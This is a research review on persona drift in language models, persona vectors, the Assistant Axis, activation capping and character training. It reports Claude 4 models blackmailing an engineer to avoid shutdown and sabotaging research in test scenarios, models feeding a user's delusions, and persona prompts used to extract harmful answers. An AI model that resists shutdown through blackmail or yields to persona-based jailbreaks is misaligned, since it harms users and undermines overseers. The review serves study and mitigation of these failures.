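Some roles become more pronounced instead. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gave simulated patients a standard symptom questionnaire. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, the score was identical in all 50 separate runs. But over nine exchanges of neutral conversation, symptom scores rose in four of five models. It is hard to tell whether the models were drifting towards their defaults, because their scores without a persona were spread over nearly the whole scale. The near-perfect agreement between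 runs is also weak evidence of accuracy, since the simulated patients tended to score higher than the published cases they were based on.

### The default Assistant in long coding sessions

Programmers now use agents such as Claude Code for sessions in which the model reads files, runs commands and corrects its work over thousands of steps. When a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a process called *compaction*. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 such sessions from volunteers to find out whether the model keeps its default Assistant persona throughout.

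The researchers copied a session at several points and asked the model a short unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. In one example, a model said it had no preferences after the filler but chose Python after the real session.

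In the main comparison, 23 models from ten organizations continued from the same session of 1,242 user turns. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift. Newer models are not always steadier. Among the models Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had a gap close to zero, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell between them.

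Across the full collection, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Compaction made almost no difference (an average change of −0.03 over 169 compactions). Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the answers about as much as the real session did, so the drift seems to come from reading this kind of text rather than from the history of a particular project.

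The size of the effect depends on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165. Judges from five model families disagreed even on whether the average was positive or negative, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. They agreed, however, that Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Simple counts of hedging phrases, stated preferences and answer length, which don't rely on a judge, also showed a shift in the original session. "Drift" here mostly means that the model talked about itself more freely, since models still answered direct questions about their identity much as a standard assistant would.

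In the 23-model comparison, every model continued a transcript that Claude had written, so models from other companies may have been imitating Claude's manner. Ding and colleagues did not test every model on its own sessions.

The shift had some practical drawbacks. When told to output a single command with no introduction, four Anthropic models broke the format more often after the real session than after filler. Several models from other companies kept to the format but wrote much longer answers. But when models continued the same task, the real session helped them call software tools correctly, probably because it contained the relevant file names and error messages.

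Ding and colleagues then inserted a short exchange, about 78 tokens long, which stated that the model was an AI assistant and demonstrated the expected format. Scores rose to near the maximum for nearly all models. But the exchange also stated that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which nearly dictates the answer to a question about its favorite language. On four other formatting tasks, the exchange raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, no more than a placebo exchange that did not mention the persona, so almost any short, orderly exchange may restore an assistant's manner.

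### Models that talk to each other

A model's behavior can also change with its conversation partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side told to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Each model debated a copy of itself in some runs and a different model in others.

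Debates between copies ended in a region of embedding space typical of that model, whatever the topic. This gave the researchers a reference point for measuring influence. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the points where models A and B end up when they debate themselves, and $m_{A|B}$ the point where A ends up when it debates B. The pull of B on A is

$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B}-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\|s_B-s_A\|^2}$$

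A value of 0 means A did not move towards B's usual end point, and 1 means it moved the full distance in that direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. On average, two partners ended 24% closer together than they did when each debated itself. They also moved a long way in directions unrelated to the partner's usual end point, so a mixed debate is more than a blend of the two.

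Some of this influence was visible in the text. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made their partners more flattering. Models varied in how well they kept their assigned sides. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften whichever side they took, and some GPT models told to oppose a statement became more supportive of it. Grok remained strongly supportive, but it also leaned that way without an assigned side, so its default position may explain its consistency.

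Models' small tendencies may also reinforce each other when there is no human to change the subject. Ko and Geiping describe a 2025 Anthropic report in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made mostly of symbols.

Some of the persona drift in conversations between models comes from how software presents the transcript. If the labels don't make clear which earlier lines were a model's own, it may begin to echo its partner. Luo and Laban compared an ordinary labeled transcript with one that marked every line as "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the model about to speak, using 50 personas, three conversations per persona and three models. The new labels reduced drift in all three models, and human checkers found no echoing left. Conversations between models may therefore make personas look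 weaker than they are.

### When to remind a model, and what to say

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeating a role to a model keeps the role from fading. In 1,200 conversations, a simulated student with ADHD told a friend about the school day. Four models played the student, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. After every four messages, four AI judges rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54.

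Some students received no reminder. Others received either the whole persona description again or two sentences telling them to remember their persona. The reminders came at three fixed times or whenever the score had moved too far from its first value. In a final condition, a separate model compared the student's recent behavior with the first rating and wrote a specific correction. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline after reminders became possible.

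| | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reminder | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear overall advantage and saved no effort, since these students usually received four or five generic reminders instead of three. The benefit of a reminder was also brief. With the fixed schedules, scores stayed roughly level over stretches that included a reminder and fell by about five points over stretches without one. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply, so a permanent reminder might have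 had a longer effect.

The model that wrote the specific corrections was given the student's ratings on each of the 18 symptoms, an advantage the other reminders lacked. The same judges then used the same symptoms to decide whether the corrections had worked, so some of the improvement may be better performance on the questionnaire rather than a more believable student. Even with this advantage, the student's score dropped by more than a quarter. A reminder such as "you have stopped losing your train of thought" is probably more useful than "remember your persona", but the experiment does not separate the benefit of the wording from that of the ratings.

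### A persona that goes missing

In February 2026, an agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting as if Paul were somebody else. It also said it could not message its user on Discord, the service they were talking on. The software had been waking Paul at intervals for automatic checks, known as heartbeats. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, initially suspected that these repetitive checks had worn the persona away.

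That explanation was wrong. With the persona present on every turn, 46 tests produced no failures, even when he replayed the original conversation word for word. The cause was a software fault. When a session began, the software put the persona into the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. It left the persona out whenever the session resumed, though the conversation history was still there.

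Reproducing the fault caused 37 of 40 sessions to fail, compared with none of the 20 sessions in which the persona stayed in the system prompt. A single heartbeat was enough to cause a failure. None of 20 sessions failed when a person had instead just talked with Paul and referred to the persona often, so the conversation history could maintain the role for at least a short time. Putting the persona back restored Paul in every case tested.

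The failure was sometimes invisible, because 13 of the 37 affected agents went back to chatting normally when the user objected. In a further test, agents that had recovered this way were asked, "who am I talking to right now?" Under scoring rules fixed in advance, none of 18 identified itself as Paul, compared with 15 of 17 agents that still had the persona in the system prompt. When the greeting did not mention Paul's name, all ten agents without the persona seemed normal but said they were Claude when asked.

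This is a sudden return to the default Assistant. A model whose instructions no longer mention Paul is arguably right to call itself Claude, but the danger is that a user could go on confiding in "Paul" without any sign of the change. The experiments covered one model and one type of software, so other agents may react differently to the same fault.

### What personality questionnaires measure

Many studies of personas use questionnaires written for people. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters statements such as "Is a reliable worker" to rate from 1 to 5. They shuffled the statements into 250 orders and kept the temperature at 0, so order was the main source of variation. Larger models were steadier, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations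 above 0.3. A statement's ratings would have a standard deviation of 0.3 if one in ten were a point away from the others.

Rewording the statements added variation in the largest models. Letting models reason before they answered did too, perhaps because they produced different justifications each time. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior. However, they measured ratings rather than behavior, so their data support the more modest conclusion that a single questionnaire score is unreliable.

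Other researchers have found more stability, partly because they varied different things. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models' default scores hardly changed over five repetitions under neutral conditions, but shifted when the prompt described a particular place or event. *CAPE*, by Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, found that seven models answered more consistently when given the earlier conversation. Tosato and colleagues found this improvement only in models with at least 50 billion parameters, while smaller models became much less consistent.

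Post-training seems to make personality scores more stable. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that variability on the Big Five traits fell by 40%. The tuned models also rated themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. These changes could reflect a more definite character, but they could equally reflect diversity collapse, because a model that nearly always picks the same number will get a stable personality score whether or not it has a stable personality.

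Behavior is the better test, and the personality scores predicted it poorly. Han and colleagues gave 12 tuned models tasks that psychologists have linked to personality, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether a model changes its answer to a moral dilemma to agree with the user. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its agreeableness score but had no measurable effect on how often it gave in to the user.

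Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters matched the human direction 82% of the time, and it was the only model clearly above chance. The test also assumes that a trait should lead to the same behavior in a model as in a person. A model could have steady habits of its own that a questionnaire designed for people is poorly suited to find. A score that stays the same for fifty rounds is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its assigned role.

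### Which causes researchers have tested

Li and colleagues proposed an explanation based on attention. For each new token, the network scores every earlier token, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, so new text can reduce the share left for the opening instructions. If all scores were equal, a 200-token persona description would get half of the attention after 200 tokens of conversation and about 1% after 20,000. Real scores are far from equal, and a model can learn to keep giving its instructions high scores. Li and colleagues tested a remedy, *split-softmax*, which keeps the instructions' share from falling too low, and it compared well with two other methods. That result supports a role for attention, although emphasizing the instructions might reduce drift whatever its cause.

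Fading attention cannot fully explain why personas fade. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas faded faster during ordinary requests than during interviews, even at equal numbers of tokens. Lost text was not the cause either, because none of their conversations exceeded the model's maximum length. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* compared instructions to do something with instructions to avoid something in 4,416 trials with 12 models. Compliance with the prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with the positive instructions stayed at 100%.

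The explanation offered there is that following a positive instruction adds examples to the conversation. Every gruff remark by the ship's doctor gives the model another one to imitate, but his ignorance of penicillin adds nothing to the text. The same reasoning would explain why interviews preserved the characters, since almost every answer in an interview displays the role. It also fits the persona account in the previous section. If a model infers from the text who is speaking, a page of plainly written recipes is evidence that the speaker is the default Assistant. These experiments did not directly test whether models make that inference.

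Other explanations remain proposals. Leins and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable may pull them away from difficult characters, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the habits a model learned in training outweigh a short description. The best-tested causes are practical, such as confusing speaker labels and a missing system prompt. When researchers changed these, the models' behavior changed too. To find out why a persona fades while its description is still there, researchers have begun to track drift in the network's internal activity. They have also begun to train models against that drift.

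## Inside the network: locating and holding a persona

Most of the drift tests so far relied on what a model writes. Researchers who have a model's parameters can also record the numbers it computes as it generates each token, some of which depend on which character is speaking. By changing these numbers while the model runs, researchers can strengthen a persona or keep it stable without adding anything to the prompt. Outsiders can do this only with open models, so the evidence comes from models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, not from current versions of ChatGPT or Claude.

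### A trait as a direction

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen 3 32B). After each layer, the model represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper. *Where is the Mind?* explains that certain directions in this space correspond to features of the text, such as the name Michael or the fact that someone plays basketball. The further a point lies along a direction, the more strongly the corresponding feature is present.

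If $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the distance along the direction is the *projection*:

$$\langle h, v\rangle = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

In a model with only two activations, gruffness might have the direction (0.8, 0.6). An answer from the ship's doctor with activations (4, 3) would have a projection of 5 onto that direction, and an answer from the default Assistant with activations (1, −1) would have a projection of 0.2.

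### Extracting a persona vector

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for single traits such as evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and hallucination (making things up). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) set out the method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*:

1. Researchers write instructions that ask for the trait and others that ask for its opposite.
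2. The model answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction.
3. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail either test.
4. At one chosen layer, they average the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for each side, and subtract one average from the other.

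The result is

$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

where $\bar h^{+}$ is the average for answers that show the trait and $\bar h^{-}$ the average for answers that show its opposite. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions. It keeps everything that differs, so if the rude answers are also shorter, the vector for rudeness will partly stand for brevity.

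### Monitoring, steering and fine-tuning

Researchers monitor a trait by averaging the model's activations over an answer and projecting the result onto the trait's vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) did this for models playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and also used an AI judge's ratings and the models' moves.

To *steer* a model, they add a multiple of the vector to the activations at every token:

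$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive α strengthens the trait, and a negative α weakens it. In *PERSONA* (2026), trait scores rose steadily with α, but traits that conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, barely changed even under strong steering.

Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for seven traits in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. According to *Where is the Mind?*, these vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality, and steering could control the change. Developers can also use the vectors to filter out training examples that would push a model towards an unwanted trait.

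Another use is *preventative steering*, in which the developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait throughout fine-tuning and removes it when the model goes into use. *Where is the Mind?* notes that simple kinds of fine-tuning can amount to adding a fixed vector to the activations, which helps explain why this could work. If fitting the training examples requires a shift of 3 along the "evil" direction and the developer supplies that shift, training does not have to build it into the parameters, and the shift disappears when the developer removes the vector. Inoculation prompting works on the same principle but uses an instruction instead of a vector. When *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compared several such methods, preventative steering worked better at a strength of 5 than at 1.

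### What persona vectors cannot do

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two open models. It classed a trait as natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if the model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10 points, and all other traits were classed as intractable.

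| | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

The natural traits included all nine related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness. Steering most affected exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly brings out behavior that departs from a model's defaults. The scale exaggerates this pattern because a trait that starts at 90 can gain at most 10 points.

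The evil trait was intractable in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples. A vector from a fine-tuned copy of the model still worked, so a failed extraction does not prove a model has no direction for the trait.

Building a character out of separate traits is also difficult because the traits can interfere with each other. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, two steerable traits sometimes weakened each other so much that neither came through. This never happened when one of the two was a natural trait. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one study in which the directions for the Big Five traits depended on one another, and another in which such directions worked better for detecting traits than for producing them.

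Adding a vector to a running model takes very little compute, but finding a good one takes more. Zeng and colleagues needed about 10 GPU hours per trait for a full search over layers and strengths.

### The Assistant Axis

Chen and colleagues looked for one trait at a time. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and looked for the default Assistant among them.

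They drew up 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, including editor, jester, oracle and hive. Each role had five prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question asked for the model's view of people who take credit for others' work. GPT-4.1 mini sorted the answers into those that fully played the role, those in which the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the role, and those that did not play it. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations separately for the first two groups, so one role could yield two vectors. Each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

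They then applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the next largest spread, and so on. A few directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles: 4 in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

The first component was much the same in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and bohemians towards the other. Lu and colleagues also recorded 1,200 answers from each model without an assigned role. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme role vectors, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from one end of the first component, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest end of the next nine. The analysis did not use these default answers, so the method did not force them to one end.

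The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* by a simpler calculation:

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R} r_k$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average for the default answers and $r_1,\dots,r_R$ are the vectors of the fully played roles. At the middle layer of each model, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component, where 1 means the same direction.

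The first component may partly reflect how the researchers built the data. In each model, at least a hundred of the vectors came from answers in which the model only partly kept its identity as an AI. Including them may have increased the variation in how fully the model was role-playing. The role components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers.

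### Was the axis there before post-training?

Any persona directions in a base model must come from its training text. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruction-tuned version. The default Assistant's answers again lay at one end of the first component.

This suggests that the base model already distinguished between characters in nearly the same way, but the researchers compared the components in only this one pair of models. The base model also read the instruction-tuned model's answers instead of writing its own, and two closely related networks are likely to represent the same text similarly. The test shows that the base model could tell these characters apart when reading their answers, but it doesn't show that the base model would have played them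 in the same way.

In a second test, the researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis from each model's instruction-tuned version and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. In base models, the axis therefore seems to represent helpful people, and its association with being an AI probably came later.

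Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide stronger evidence for single traits, because their base models wrote the answers themselves. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor from 17 checkpoints of the Olmo 3 base model. The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training, although humor developed much later than evil. Some of the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective after DPO, but not after SFT. The results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B. They fit the persona selection model, in which post-training mostly adjusts characters that a network has already learned.

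### What steering shows about cause

A direction could correlate with a persona without affecting it. Steering tests whether it has an effect by changing the activations along that direction and checking whether the answers change.

Lu and colleagues gave the models roles close to the Assistant, such as economist and debugger. When they asked Qwen, in the role of an economist, where it came from, its answer normally named Alibaba as its developer. After they steered it away from the Assistant, its answer was that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma produce mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role.

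People sometimes assign a model a persona to get it to answer harmful requests, and the researchers collected 1,100 such prompts as a test. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the share of harmful answers, mostly because the models gave harmless advice instead.

These results show that the axis influences which character a model plays, but not that the network itself uses the axis to choose one. Strong steering can push activations into a range they never reach in ordinary use, and this may be what produces the mystical voice. Other directions might work equally well, because steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable, according to a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that Zeng and colleagues cite.

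### Conversations that move a model

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in conversations with the three open models. Each pairing produced 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics.

The models stayed close to the default Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. This held for all three models and all three simulated users.

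Models stayed near the default when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. They moved away from it when users confided in them emotionally, pressed them to reflect on their own workings, or asked for a piece in a particular author's voice. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. The model's position therefore depends mainly on the latest message rather than on a gradual loss of the persona, though earlier turns still matter indirectly because they influence that message. In one conversation, Qwen started in an assigned role far from the Assistant, and a series of practical questions brought it back.

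The coding result may not hold for long sessions. Ding and colleagues found drift in much longer sessions, although they measured it in the models' answers rather than in their activations.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) describes a possible counterpart to emotional drift in smaller models. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into a small number of active features. Some features distinguished the Assistant's detached answers from what the paper calls "Immersive Simulation Mode", in which the model is absorbed in a role or story. Strong emotion from a user sometimes activated this mode even when the model had no assigned role, and its answers became theatrical. Gemma 3 4B entered the mode immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns.

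### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every answer, including those that need no correction, and can reduce a model's abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed *activation capping*, which acts only when the projection onto the Assistant Axis falls below a chosen floor τ:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0\big)$$

Here $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1. Suppose $v$ is (0.8, 0.6), τ is 3, and a token has activations (2, −1).

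- The projection is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1, which is 2 below the floor.
- The minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2) to the activations.
- The new activations are (3.6, 0.2), and their projection is exactly 3.

Only the position along the axis has changed. If the projection had been 4, the minimum would have been 0 and the activations would not have changed.

The researchers tried different floors and layers on Qwen and Llama. They got the best results by capping layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, and they set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role data. On the test with 1,100 prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the reduction as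 "roughly 50%".

Capping is a partial defence. Without it, the prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the answers harmful. The researchers also chose the settings on the same prompts and benchmarks they used to report the result, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new ones.

Anthropic describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behavior unchanged. However, the chosen floor is close to the default Assistant's average, so capping may slightly alter many ordinary answers. Judging by the benchmark scores, it did little harm to the skills tested.

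Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations in which a model had given harmful answers. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing delusions about AI consciousness and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it answered the same messages more cautiously, without encouraging the delusions. In two others, models had encouraged distressed users to withdraw from other people, while the capped versions suggested seeking support from others. These cases are better evidence than ordinary steering that drift contributes to harm, because preventing the drift also prevented the harmful answers. But the cases are few, and a real user would have responded differently to the capped answers.

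### Would capping spoil role-play?

A floor that keeps a model near the default Assistant is likely to work against characters far from it. The gruff ship's doctor, for example, might still be a doctor but become less gruff. Lu and colleagues did not measure this, since none of their four benchmarks tests fiction or acting. In one replayed conversation, the capped Qwen still accepted an assigned role but refused unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives, which is encouraging for simple roles. However, requests for a particular authorial voice were among those that moved models away from the Assistant, so capping would probably interfere with some legitimate creative writing.

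Capping may affect role-play and stories differently. Danilov and colleagues compared Gemma's default answers with its answers as four assigned personas, including an English teacher and a dog, and with stories it wrote. The assigned personas kept many of the features active in the default Assistant, but story characters shared very few of them. If larger models work the same way, capping might disturb fiction more than role-play. Danilov and colleagues did not test capping, however, and they found only a handful of features that specifically brought out the Assistant.

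The capping formula would work with any direction, so a developer could in principle compute a vector for the doctor and set a floor along it, but Lu and colleagues tested only the Assistant Axis. Even if such a floor kept the doctor gruff, it might not stop him from mentioning penicillin.

### What an average over roles hides

Averaging the role vectors can cancel out important differences between roles. Suppose the default Assistant is at (5, 0), an angel at (−3, 6) and a demon at (−3, −6), where the second number stands for kindness. The two roles average to (−3, 0). The axis from there to (5, 0) has no kindness component, so the angel and the demon have the same projection onto it.

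The real models behaved similarly. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers to later questions. Across all roles, distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). A monitor based on the axis can therefore detect that a model has left its default persona, but identifying the new persona requires other vectors.

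The first component also depends on which roles the researchers choose. *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 75 social roles, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. Its first component ran from individuals to large institutions and accounted for 53% of the variation in Qwen3-8B. This direction had cosine similarities of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant Axis in the two models compared, and the default Assistant was not at the end of it. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used another set of personas, and its first component ran from refusal to frustration.

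These results weaken the claim that closeness to the Assistant is the main way models organize characters. They do not refute the Assistant Axis itself, because Lu and colleagues define it as a difference between two averages, which exists whether or not it is the largest difference in the data. The assumption of a straight line may also be too simple. *PersonaManifold* (2026) treats the space of personas as curved, and Lu and colleagues think a single direction probably misses part of the Assistant.

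### Replication in other languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B from 30 of the roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis, about as close as two of their own runs to each other, so the English result does not depend on the full list of roles.

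Translating the prompts into 30 other languages changed the axis. Similarity to the English axis averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.89, so random error explains little of the gap. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less like the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62.

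This matters for capping because the default Assistant's average fell below the English floor in all 30 languages. A company that applied the English setting everywhere would alter ordinary answers in every other language, most of all in those with the least text. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the Assistant on a set of harmful requests, each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did, a small but measurable difference. GPT-5.6 Sol made all the translations, and no native speakers checked them.

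Yoo and colleagues found similar trends in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, so their three models were the same ones Lu and colleagues had used. Lu and colleagues had switched off Qwen's reasoning, and the other two models had not been trained to reason. It is still unknown whether the axis takes the same form in the reasoning models that most people now use.

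## Training a character into the model

Activation capping holds a model near the persona it already has. A developer who wants a different default persona without using a prompt has to train it into the parameters. Developers call this *character training*, and users notice the results. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so many people objected that the company restored the older model for paying users within about a day, as Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training*.

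### From a written character to training data

Character training starts from a text, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec, which lists the behavior OpenAI wants from its models. Neither company publishes its full method, but Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe parts of Anthropic's in *Teaching Claude Why*.

Developers can turn such a text into training data in several ways. Anthropic's 2023 constitution consisted largely of instructions for choosing the better of two answers, which a model can apply in place of human raters. Developers can also put the text in a model's prompt, have the model write answers that fit it, and delete the text before they train on those answers. The model then learns to answer that way without the text in its prompt. Or they can generate articles and stories about the character and train on them as if they were ordinary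 web pages, a method Anthropic calls *synthetic document fine-tuning*.

Kutasov and colleagues used the second method to build a set of conversations they call "difficult advice". They split the constitution into sections and generated situations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised the user's message. It was then told to follow the constitution and answer the message. Finally, it reread the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote its answer to fit the section better.

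### Examples with and without reasons

Anthropic needed this data because its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional test scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often each copy blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
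| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples in which the model discussed its values as well as taking the right action helped much more than thousands of examples of the right action alone, which helped only a little even though the situations were nearly the same. The advice data did as well as the largest set of dilemmas with a fraction of the text, even though its conversations have the user facing the dilemma and the model only giving advice.

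Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their experiment doesn't fully separate the two. To get answers with more reasoning, they prompted the model with a paragraph about honesty, transparency and deference to human decisions, which may have improved the answers in other ways too. The final rewriting step was also crucial. Without it, the rate of harmful choices after training on the advice data was 19%, even though a first draft of ethical advice would normally contain reasons as well. Good explanations clearly worked better than examples alone, but it is uncertain which part of a good explanation is responsible for the improvement.

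Training a model on near-copies of a test can also hide its misbehavior in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas very similar to those in a blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. It still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Models also learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information written as questions and answers. But the models did not fully identify with the character they had read about. They gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this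 gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a test scenario that gave the AI a name other than Claude.

### Open Character Training, step by step

Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's experiments because they don't have the models or the data. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete method in *Open Character Training*, with the code, the data and the trained models. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

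The first step is to write a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. The humorous persona's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The other personas are sarcastic, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (a candid assistant that puts humanity's good first) and misaligned (a saboteur whose advice only looks helpful).

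In the second step, *distillation*, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its context. The small model answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. Some prompts come from a general collection. The researchers wrote others to bring out particular traits, and another model generated more like these.

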